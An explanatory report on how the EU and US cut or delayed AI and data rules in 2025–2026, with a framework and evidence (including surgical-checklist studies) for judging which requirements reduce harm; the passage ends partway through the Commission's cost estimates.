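# Which AI and data rules reduce harm and which are paperwork: the evidence behind simplification

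## The rules being cut and what has changed so far

Between 2016 and 2024 the European Union, the US federal government and several US states wrote rules on how organisations may use personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Since January 2025 governments in the EU and US have cut, postponed or rewritten many of these rules, usually arguing that they cost too much to comply with and hold back innovation.

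Each of these laws contains several kinds of rule. The AI Act, for example, includes bans, duties to test and document, a staff-training duty, a public register and labels for synthetic images. There is no reason to expect these rules to prevent equal amounts of harm, and some may prevent none. The same bill can harmlessly drop a form that nobody reads and also do considerable harm by dropping a test that would have caught a faulty medical device.

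Simplification lowers the cost of complying with a rule while keeping its level of protection, whereas deregulation lowers the protection too. Replacing a forty-page form with a two-page one is simplification if the regulator still gets the facts it needs, and deregulation if it doesn't. Reformers nearly always say they are simplifying. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne promising simpler data rules "while maintaining established policy goals". Trade unions, consumer groups and civil society organisations have called the Digital Omnibus the greatest step backwards for digital fundamental rights, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Companies found the cuts too slow, Stan (2026) reported in July in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

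### What the two EU laws require, and of whom

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations based in the EU, and to those elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a legal ground to use data, such as consent or "legitimate interests", and faces stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people how it uses their data and let them see, correct and often delete it. It must also keep records, assess the risks before any high-risk use (a data protection impact assessment), and report most data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, and gives that person a right to human intervention. Fines can reach €20 million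 or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The consent rule behind cookie banners comes from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002.

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the supermarket that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell into the EU. It has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. It also sets transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content, and separate rules for the general-purpose models on which many products are built. Most other software has almost no obligations under the Act.

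Most of the Act covers high-risk systems, which it defines by use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit, biometrics and migration. Annex I lists product-safety laws, so AI used as a safety component in a medical device or a lift can also count as high-risk. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show through a conformity assessment that it has met these requirements. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers have fewer duties, which include following the instructions, keeping logs and assigning competent people to oversee the system. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

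### The AI Omnibus

The European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament settled their positions in March 2026. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is generally known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

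The change with the largest practical effect is the delay to the high-risk duties. For Annex III uses, such as hiring tools, the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of sixteen months. For AI in products, such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, a delay of twelve months. The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the technical standards were ready. The Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations.

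The official justification for the delay is that the standards for meeting the duties in practice were late and many national authorities were not ready. This is a real problem, because a small firm can hardly plan a conformity assessment around an unfinished standard. But the job applicant goes without the Act's high-risk protections in the meantime, so under the definition above the delay is deregulation while it lasts.

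Some systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under Article 111 of the Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union clarified that if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt. A provider that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software changes often, so many providers will lose the exemption, though how many depends on which changes regulators treat as significant. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

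The postponement does not formally cover post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting, which are in a later chapter of the Act that still takes effect in August 2026. But these duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is hard to see who would have to comply before December 2027.

The training duty survived in a weaker form. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to take measures to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament objected and largely won. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A firm that does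 nothing is therefore still in breach, though one that runs an ineffective course probably is not.

Lawmakers adopted the proposed relief for mid-sized firms almost unchanged. The AI Act already gave small and medium-sized enterprises certain privileges, and several of these now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition but employ fewer than 750 people. These companies may submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside assessment bodies must accept, and the law states explicitly that their quality management may be proportionate to their size. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance, so this change fits the definition of simplification fairly well.

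The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and large companies face whichever is higher. Mid-caps now face whichever is lower, so the maximum for a company with €100 million in turnover falls from €15 million to €3 million. This reduces the penalty for a breach but saves no paperwork. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for banned practices.

#### Overlap with product law

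Manufacturers had complained about having to comply with both the AI Act and their own sector's safety law. Parliament's March position would have moved all the product laws in question into the part of Annex I where the sectoral law takes over, but the final text moves only machinery. The Commission must now write the corresponding AI requirements, from risk management to incident reporting, into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, they are not yet in place. If the Commission carries them over faithfully and on time, the level of protection will stay the same and machinery manufacturers will have one fewer law to follow.

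For the other product laws, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 cases in which a law already gives protection equal to or higher than a specific AI Act duty. It may then limit that duty, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. Officials must therefore check case by case whether the common complaint that the duty duplicates existing rules is correct. The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", so a feature that only assists the user or improves performance no longer makes a product's AI high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

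#### The register of exempted systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system from an Annex III use, such as hiring or credit, if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 Act required the provider to write down its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal would have removed the database requirement.

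The final law keeps the registration duty. In recital 22 the legislators explain that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, also reads the duty as mandatory, with less information to supply. The legislators deleted points 7 and 9 of the list in Annex VIII, section B. In the 2024 text, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 named the member states where the provider had made it available. An entry must still identify the provider, the system, its purpose and the Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on.

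The register will show a journalist or a rejected applicant that a provider has exempted itself, and under which heading, but not why. National authorities can demand the full assessment, but the register gives the public no right to it. No provider has to make such an entry until 2 December 2027, because Article 6 does not apply to these systems before then.

#### Smaller edits, and additions

Several changes save effort with little apparent loss of protection. A deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment may refer to it in its fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating it. The Commission will publish a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans by September 2027 instead of the binding one the original Act called for, but the plans themselves remain compulsory. Providers whose image, video, audio or text generators were on the market before 2 August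 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to mark the output as artificial.

One procedural change could have a drawback. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents kept under the AI Act, so they depend on that authority's diligence. It has to respond without undue delay, and the rights bodies keep any direct powers that other laws give them.

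The Omnibus also added rules. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems for making sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, became the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. The legislators also widened an existing permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they added no new duty to look for bias.

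### The Data Omnibus

The Commission published a second proposal, on data, in November 2025 (COM(2025) 837). It would amend the GDPR and the cookie rules, change how companies report cyber incidents, and repeal or merge several smaller laws, including the regulation on fairness between online platforms and their business users (Council of the EU, 2026). None of it is law, and the GDPR applies unchanged.

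The Commission's most disputed proposal was that information which could identify someone is not necessarily "personal data" for every organisation that holds it. This matters most for pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name and somebody else keeps the key. A company without the key could have treated such records as outside the GDPR and trained AI models on them freely. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, and one of their heads, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". By March 2026 the member states had dropped the proposal from their first compromise draft. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, found that the draft also dropped changes to the structure of Article 22 and to the definition of scientific research.

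The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance to come from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators. Companies could train AI on personal data without consent where they have a legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Companies could also use sensitive data for AI training and biometric checks, under new safeguards. Rudl calls the legal ground for training shaky. The Council's position is still more modest than the Commission's, since the data would stay under the GDPR, with its rights and regulators.

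On cookies, by contrast, the Council rejected the one idea that civil society had welcomed. The Commission had proposed letting people set their tracking choice once, for example in the browser, and requiring websites to respect it for at least six months. France and Germany warned that this could harm European business. The Council would instead keep the present consent rule and extend the list of purposes that need no consent, such as audience measurement and device security. It would also stop websites from asking again for four months after a person has accepted or refused. Germany, which thought three months was enough, had also wanted the Commission to study the effects of the change beforehand, according to government sources cited by Rudl.

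A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to file reports under several EU laws, and the Commission proposed a single EU portal for all of them. According to White, the Council prefers one entry point in each member state, with common notification rules. The Commission also wanted controllers to notify regulators only of data breaches likely to cause a high risk, and within 96 hours instead of 72.

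The proposals cannot go further until Parliament has a position, and the final negotiations between the three institutions have not begun. noyb's *Ranking*, from the privacy organisation, counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on the GDPR and cookie provisions. In October, Parliament's position was expected in February 2027. That now looks optimistic. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, wrote in its *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that Parliament's talks had paused because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. The confederation is lobbying for a faster and deeper reform, so it has a reason to exaggerate the delay, but little reason to invent it.

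### The United States

Federal AI rules were less extensive to begin with, and most rested on presidential orders, which a new president can cancel in a day. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. In April the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The new rules kept more of the old requirements than the rhetoric suggested, as agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their impact and arrange human oversight.

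Another order, issued in April 2025, was not specifically about AI but may matter more to people rejected by an algorithm. It made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for agencies. Under these rules, a practice that looks neutral can still be unlawful because it disadvantages one group. Much of the legal pressure to check hiring and lending models for bias comes from these rules. The statutes remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

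The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but one issued in December 2025 can make them expensive to defend. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and singled out Colorado.

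Colorado's law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered businesses that used high-risk AI in decisions on employment, housing, healthcare, insurance, education and financial services. They would have had to run a risk management programme, carry out yearly impact assessments, inform consumers, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state attorney general would have enforced the law. Industry fought it, and Governor Jared Polis also had doubts. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened. On 14 May a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the old one. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts this history.

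The replacement keeps part of the old act, scraps part, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. LawFuel also mentions a federal court injunction before the repeal, but it would make no difference in December 2026, when the old law is gone and the new one has yet to start. Because SB 24-205 never applied, there is no record of it preventing a discriminatory decision or ruining a business, and both sides argued from forecasts.

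In September 2026 the White House moved partway back towards oversight through an accord with leading AI companies. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Their commitments to the president are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not break any statute.

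The table gives the position in December 2026. "Pending" marks proposals in the Data Omnibus, which have changed nothing yet.

| Requirement | Source | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular AI practices | AI Act | Kept; ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material added |
| Risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment for high-risk systems | AI Act | Delayed to December 2027 (listed uses) and August 2028 (products) |
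| Technical documentation | AI Act | Delayed; simplified form extended to mid-caps |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Act | Delayed; reworded to allow cross-references |
| AI requirements for machinery | AI Act | Moved to the Machinery Regulation; due by August 2028 |
| Staff AI literacy | AI Act | Reworded from "ensure" to "support" |
| Registration of self-exempted systems | AI Act | Kept, with no entries due before December 2027; two items of information dropped |
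| Post-market monitoring plan | AI Act | Kept; binding template dropped |
| Serious-incident reports | AI Act | Kept; in practice delayed with the high-risk rules |
| Marking of AI-generated content | AI Act | Kept; delayed to 2 December 2026 for generators already on sale |
| Data protection impact assessment | GDPR | Kept |
| Human intervention in automated decisions | GDPR | Kept; Commission's rewrite absent from the Council's first draft |
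| Data breach notification | GDPR | Kept; higher threshold and longer deadline pending |
| Cookie consent | ePrivacy Directive | Kept; more exemptions pending |
| Duty of care, risk programme, annual impact assessment, consumer disclosures | Colorado SB 24-205 | Repealed before they applied; SB 26-189 replaces them from January 2027 |
| Safety-test reports from developers of the largest models | Executive Order 14110 | Dropped, January 2025 |
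| Testing and impact assessment of federal agencies' high-impact AI | Budget office rules | Reworded, April 2025 |
| Outside auditors for leading AI companies | White House accord | Added, voluntary |

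## How to tell whether a requirement reduces harm

How much any of these changes matters depends on how much harm the requirement was preventing, or would have prevented. A requirement prevents harm only if organisations comply, complying changes what they do, and that change spares someone a loss. Suppose a law requires employers to test CV-screening software for bias against women. Most employers may ignore it. Or they may run the test, find bias and keep using the software, because the law only told them to test. Or they may fix the software, but discrimination law would have forced them to fix it anyway. The testing law achieves nothing in any of these cases, but each needs a different remedy.

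Comparisons of AI laws often assess only the text. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. The scores cover what a policy provides on paper and don't estimate enforcement or outcomes, so a law that everyone ignores could score well.

### The harm a requirement averts

The steps from duty to result fit into a simple formula:

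harm averted = B × c × e × (1 − s)

B is the harm in scope, meaning what people would lose each year in the situations the rule covers if neither it nor any overlapping rule existed. The variable c is the share of organisations that comply in substance, meaning they do what the rule is there to bring about rather than just producing the document it calls for. Compliance removes a share e of the harm, and s is the share of that reduction that other rules would achieve anyway.

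In an invented example, the harm a rule addresses is €100 million a year, one organisation in twenty complies (c = 0.05), compliance removes a fifth of the harm (e = 0.2), and other rules would have achieved half of that reduction (s = 0.5). The rule averts 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = €0.5 million a year. If inspections and fines raised c to 0.8, it would avert €8 million a year with no change to its wording.

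A rule can also avert only €0.5 million of harm for other reasons. The table compares three hypothetical rules, each covering €100 million of harm.

| What is wrong | c | e | s | Harm averted now | If everyone complied | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone complies | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | €0.5m | €10m | Enforcement |
| Compliance changes little | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | €0.5m | €1m | Redesign or repeal |
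| Another rule does the work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | €0.5m | €1m | Merging the rules |

The three rules have had equally poor results. But enforcement would make the first rule twenty times as useful, and a government that repealed it would give up the chance of that improvement. Enforcing the second would mostly produce more documents that don't help anyone.

The third rule is a candidate for merging, and US chemical regulation offers a precedent. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how the workplace safety agency and the environmental agency imposed similar accident-prevention duties on chemical plants, the first to protect workers and the second to protect the public. The agencies coordinated their programmes so that a plant could satisfy both with a single management system.

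A requirement is load-bearing if removing it, while keeping the other rules, would raise expected harm. It is procedural ballast if removing it would not raise expected harm and meeting it takes effort. A load-bearing requirement may still not be worthwhile, because it could cost €50 million to follow and prevent only €0.5 million in harm.

The phrase "given the other rules that remain" matters when one bill cuts many rules. If two duties prevent exactly the same harm, each has an s of 1 and looks redundant while the other exists, but if legislators repeal both, all the harm comes back. Officials therefore have to redo the calculation after every deletion and whenever a related rule weakens. In the US, for example, a duty to test hiring software for bias has looked less redundant since April 2025, when President Trump made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority.

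Nobody knows these four numbers precisely for any AI rule, and they partly depend on each other. The first organisations to comply are often the careful ones, which had the least harm to remove, so e may change as c rises. The formula still helps to identify which number is small.

### Why organisations comply on paper

Many AI and data rules require organisations to manage a risk without specifying how. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation. A regulator can prescribe a technology or procedure, set a limit on the harmful result, or require firms to analyse their own risks and plan for them. The AI Act's risk management duty and the GDPR's data protection impact assessment mainly take the last approach.

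Prescribing a technology works when firms are alike and their methods are stable, and limiting results works when the regulator can measure them cheaply. Where neither is the case, Coglianese and Lazer argue, the firm's own knowledge is the best resource available. Neither seems to be the case for AI. A CV-screening tool and a lift controller have little in common, both change often, and an outsider can't easily see how many good applicants an employer wrongly rejected.

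The weakness is that the firm writes its own plan, so it can treat planning as a paper exercise, choose the cheapest measures, or leave out a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot. A duty to look for problems may be enough when fixing them saves the firm money, but when the benefit goes to others, the regulator also has to enforce the fix. For example, a lender will readily correct a model that approves too many bad loans, but it has less reason to correct one that rejects good borrowers from a small minority, who go to other lenders without learning why they were rejected.

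The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what counted as compliance, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which displayed commitment whether or not they changed who got hired. Judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment. Such symbolic compliance is hard to dislodge once courts reward it. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors can rarely observe what matters, so they check an organisation's control systems, and organisations learn to build systems that are easy to check. He called such audits "rituals of verification". In both cases, c appears high but may be low.

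Workplace safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures done in the name of safety that don't make work safer. It accumulates when organisations duplicate a procedure, specify it in needless detail, or extend it to work where the danger is absent. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from the Australian safety profession's institute, reports that building firms found new requirements easy to add after an accident and difficult to remove. Blanket rules then burdened work that didn't carry the relevant risk. A rule prevents almost no harm in such work, so the remedy is to narrow its scope. Clutter wastes hours, and staff who fill in pointless forms also grow cynical and may start treating useful forms the same way.

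### Requirements that help other requirements work

Enabling requirements, such as logs, registers and incident reports, give regulators, courts or affected people the information they need to act. Judged alone, they would be rated as preventing no harm, since keeping a log does not stop a lender from unfairly refusing someone a loan.

A fair test compares the whole set of rules with the duty and without it. The invented rule has €100 million of harm in scope, an e of 0.2 and an s of 0.5. If 30% of organisations comply when inspectors have no records to check, and 60% when they do, the main rule averts €3 million without record-keeping and €6 million with it. The record-keeping duty is therefore worth €3 million a year, all of which would show up in the main rule's results.

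An enabling requirement only works if someone uses the information it produces. US food regulators, for example, inspected fish processors about once a year and looked at a single product line. Coglianese and Lazer report that the line was not running in about half the visits, so inspectors could only review paperwork. They would have learned almost nothing without the records, but they had to depend on the firm's own account of what it had done on other days. Anyone assessing an enabling requirement should find out who reads the information, what they can do with it, and whether they could get it, or something more reliable, another way.

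Removing an enabling requirement can also make its removal look harmless. If a government abolishes incident reports, the number of reported incidents will fall.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they answer the question of whether a rule reduces harm, starting with the best.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
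| Experiment | Whether the rule itself changed conduct or harm | Rare, and may not reflect ordinary practice |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether harm fell once the rule began | Something else may have caused the fall |
| Compliance audit | How many organisations comply | Silent on whether complying helps |
| Enforcement record | Which breaches the regulator found and punished | Depends on how hard the regulator looked |
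| Incident reports | How harm happens and which safeguard failed | Covers an unknown share of incidents |

The ranking of methods depends on the question. A good audit is the best way to measure compliance (c), while an experiment usually measures the combined effect of compliance, effectiveness and overlap. If the experiment shows no benefit, it may not reveal which of the three is the reason. Regulators can run experiments without exempting anyone from the law by choosing at random whom to inspect, as some have done with workplace safety.

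Before-and-after figures are much stronger evidence when there is a comparison group. Massachusetts made heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, and the state gave the law part of the credit for an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states, without comparable programmes, also did better than the national average. The law may have helped, but by much less than 87%.

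American meat inspection shows how evidence about compliance can conflict with evidence about outcomes. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse their contamination hazards and control them. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000–01 found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet Salmonella had become 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. The reviews covered less than 1% of plants, and a flawed analysis may still have led a plant to clean up. When the department introduced the requirement, it also set limits on Salmonella and tested for it, so the limits may have caused some of the decline.

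The department already had inspectors in all its plants, but they were trained to inspect carcasses and could not judge whether a hazard plan was any good. Even constant inspection can miss widespread violations if the inspectors lack the right expertise.

Few fines can mean that organisations obey the law, that the regulator isn't looking or doesn't know what to look for, or that it settles cases without publishing them. The number and quality of inspections help to distinguish these explanations. Finding two breaches is reassuring after a thousand thorough inspections, but not after two. Complaints can't replace inspections when people don't know they have been wronged, which is a problem with New York City's law on hiring algorithms, among others. A low incident count may likewise mean that the industry is safe, that victims never find out, or that there is nobody to report to.

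#### Rare disasters

Counting accidents can't show whether a rule prevents rare disasters. If an accident has a 2% chance of happening in any year and a rule halves that to 1%, the probability of ten years without an accident is 90% with the rule and 82% without it. A decade without an accident is almost as likely if the rule does nothing, and even one accident would not prove that the rule had failed. Researchers have to study more frequent events, such as near misses, faults found in testing, and shutdown procedures that fail in drills. They also need separate grounds for believing that these events predict the disaster.

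### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a safety requirement that has been tested with nearly all of these methods. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm that they have the right patient and site, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics, and that no sponge is missing. They also introduce themselves to each other.

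*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, and each hospital had a local project leader, management support and visits from the researchers. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

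Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and published the results. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 afterwards, across 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that.

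A statistically non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. The Ontario data are compatible with effects ranging from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Ontario's records may also have missed some complications. But with so many operations, an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals would have been obvious.

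The first study may have exaggerated the benefit, which would mean that e is low. The best evidence against this comes from a Norwegian trial, reported by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals, one after another in random order, and used those still waiting as a comparison. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those in which staff completed all of it. Staff may have skipped it in the riskiest cases, which would make it look more effective than it was, but the reduction was still 7.5 percentage points when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the introduction, whether or not staff had completed the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance could explain a drop of that size in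 a trial this small.

The wider evidence is similar but not very strong. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three associated the checklist with fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in their results critically low. Most of the pooled studies were observational.

Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain because they were already doing much of what the checklist requires, which is the overlap that s measures. All four rich-country hospitals in the 2009 study already had policies on monitoring blood oxygen and giving antibiotics, though none held formal team briefings. Complications at those hospitals still fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, so overlap is probably only part of the explanation.

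Reported compliance may overstate how often staff do the required checks. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted Ontario's near-perfect figures for the surgical safety checklist in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said staff recorded the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon explained that a nurse who left it incomplete would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, but later video evidence from Denmark supports them. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller,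 Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares patients' records with recordings of 45 operations in a Copenhagen hospital. Staff had completed 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the video. The study counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have made some of the other checks silently. However, much of the checklist's purpose is to get staff to speak up.

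South Carolina put more effort into how hospitals introduced the checklist. It offered them a voluntary twelve-step programme, and deaths after surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that finished it, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative* notes that mortality did not change in hospitals that stayed out. The hospitals that chose to join and finished were probably already more committed to safety, so the programme may not explain the whole drop.

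The most likely main reason for Ontario's disappointing result is that operating room staff did not properly carry out the required steps, although nobody filmed them in 2010 to confirm this. If so, repealing the requirement would have been a mistake, and Ontario instead needed better training and a way to check compliance that did not rely on hospitals' own reports.

Haugen and colleagues also warn that researchers can no longer run a randomised trial of the checklist in countries such as the UK, where it is national policy. Legislators could avoid this problem by randomly assigning different start dates to similar organisations. The AI Act's staggered start dates don't help, because they vary by type of system, and medical devices are not a sensible comparison group for hiring tools.

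### Acting before there is proof

No AI rule has evidence as good as the surgical checklist's, and the AI Act's high-risk duties haven't started yet. If a government kept only proven requirements, it would have to drop most AI rules. Defenders of these rules reply that regulators cannot wait for proof when the harm could be grave or irreversible. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment adopted this precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

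The formula can account for much of this argument because B is expected harm. A 1% yearly chance of a €10 billion accident counts as €100 million a year, even though in most years nobody loses anything. The value of e can include uncertainty about whether a rule works. If experts see a one-in-four chance that a safety test would remove 20% of the harm, and otherwise expect no benefit, the expected e is 0.05. If compliance is 80% and other rules would provide half the benefit anyway, the test averts an expected €2 million of harm a year. The test may well be worth having before anyone has proved that it works. For a disaster from which society could not recover, expected losses in euros probably understate the case for acting.

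Precaution is a much weaker defence of a rule once there is evidence about how it works. It cannot justify leaving a rule unenforced when audits show that hardly anyone follows it, or keeping a form that regulators have never opened. It can also be used to justify too many procedures, since almost any procedure might prevent a disaster, and the construction firms that AIHS describes show what can result. A reasonable compromise is to require a plausible account of how a new rule would prevent harm, collect compliance data from the first day, and set a date for review. The same caution should apply to repeal, which in Colorado came before there was any evidence either way.

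## How governments calculate the savings

Nobody has reliably estimated how much harm these AI rules prevent, but there are official figures for what they cost. For the two EU omnibus proposals, the figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposals in November. The Commission produced it instead of a regulatory impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that normally accompanies a major EU proposal, arguing that the changes were too targeted and technical to need one.

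Officials usually estimate administrative costs with a simple multiplication:

annual cost = firms affected × hours per firm each year × hourly labour cost

If 1,000 firms each spend five hours a year on a form and an hour of staff time costs €40, the form costs €200,000 a year, and abolishing it saves that much. This method works well for forms, because officials can time people filling them in, but less well for testing a system or training staff, where the cost depends on how thoroughly a firm does the job. The calculation also assumes that every firm complies. A firm that ignores a duty saves nothing when the government repeals it, so low compliance reduces both the savings from repeal and the harm the duty prevents.

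The European Commission estimated the savings for the AI Act at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The table shows its calculations and what happened to each proposal in the AI Omnibus.

| Proposed change | Commission's calculation | Claimed saving per year | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | 1.65 million firms × 13.5% using AI × €1,000 | €222.75m | Duty kept in a weaker form |
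| Delay the high-risk duties | 34% × (€100–500m compliance + €100m verification) | €68–204m | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Move supervision of some systems to the AI Office | 62 fewer posts × €30 × 8 hours × 250 days | €3.7m, for public authorities | Largely adopted |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €8,000 × 25% | €2.5m | Adopted |
| End registration of self-exempted systems | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 | Duty kept, with two items fewer |
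| Total | | €297.2–433.2m | |

### Registration

The registration estimate concerns providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). The European Commission started with the 222,750 EU firms that have at least ten employees and use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of these developers work on high-risk uses, and that 20% of those could claim the exemption:

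222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,485 firms

Each would spend two and a half hours entering information it already had. At €40 an hour, that is €100 each, or €148,500 a year for all 1,485.

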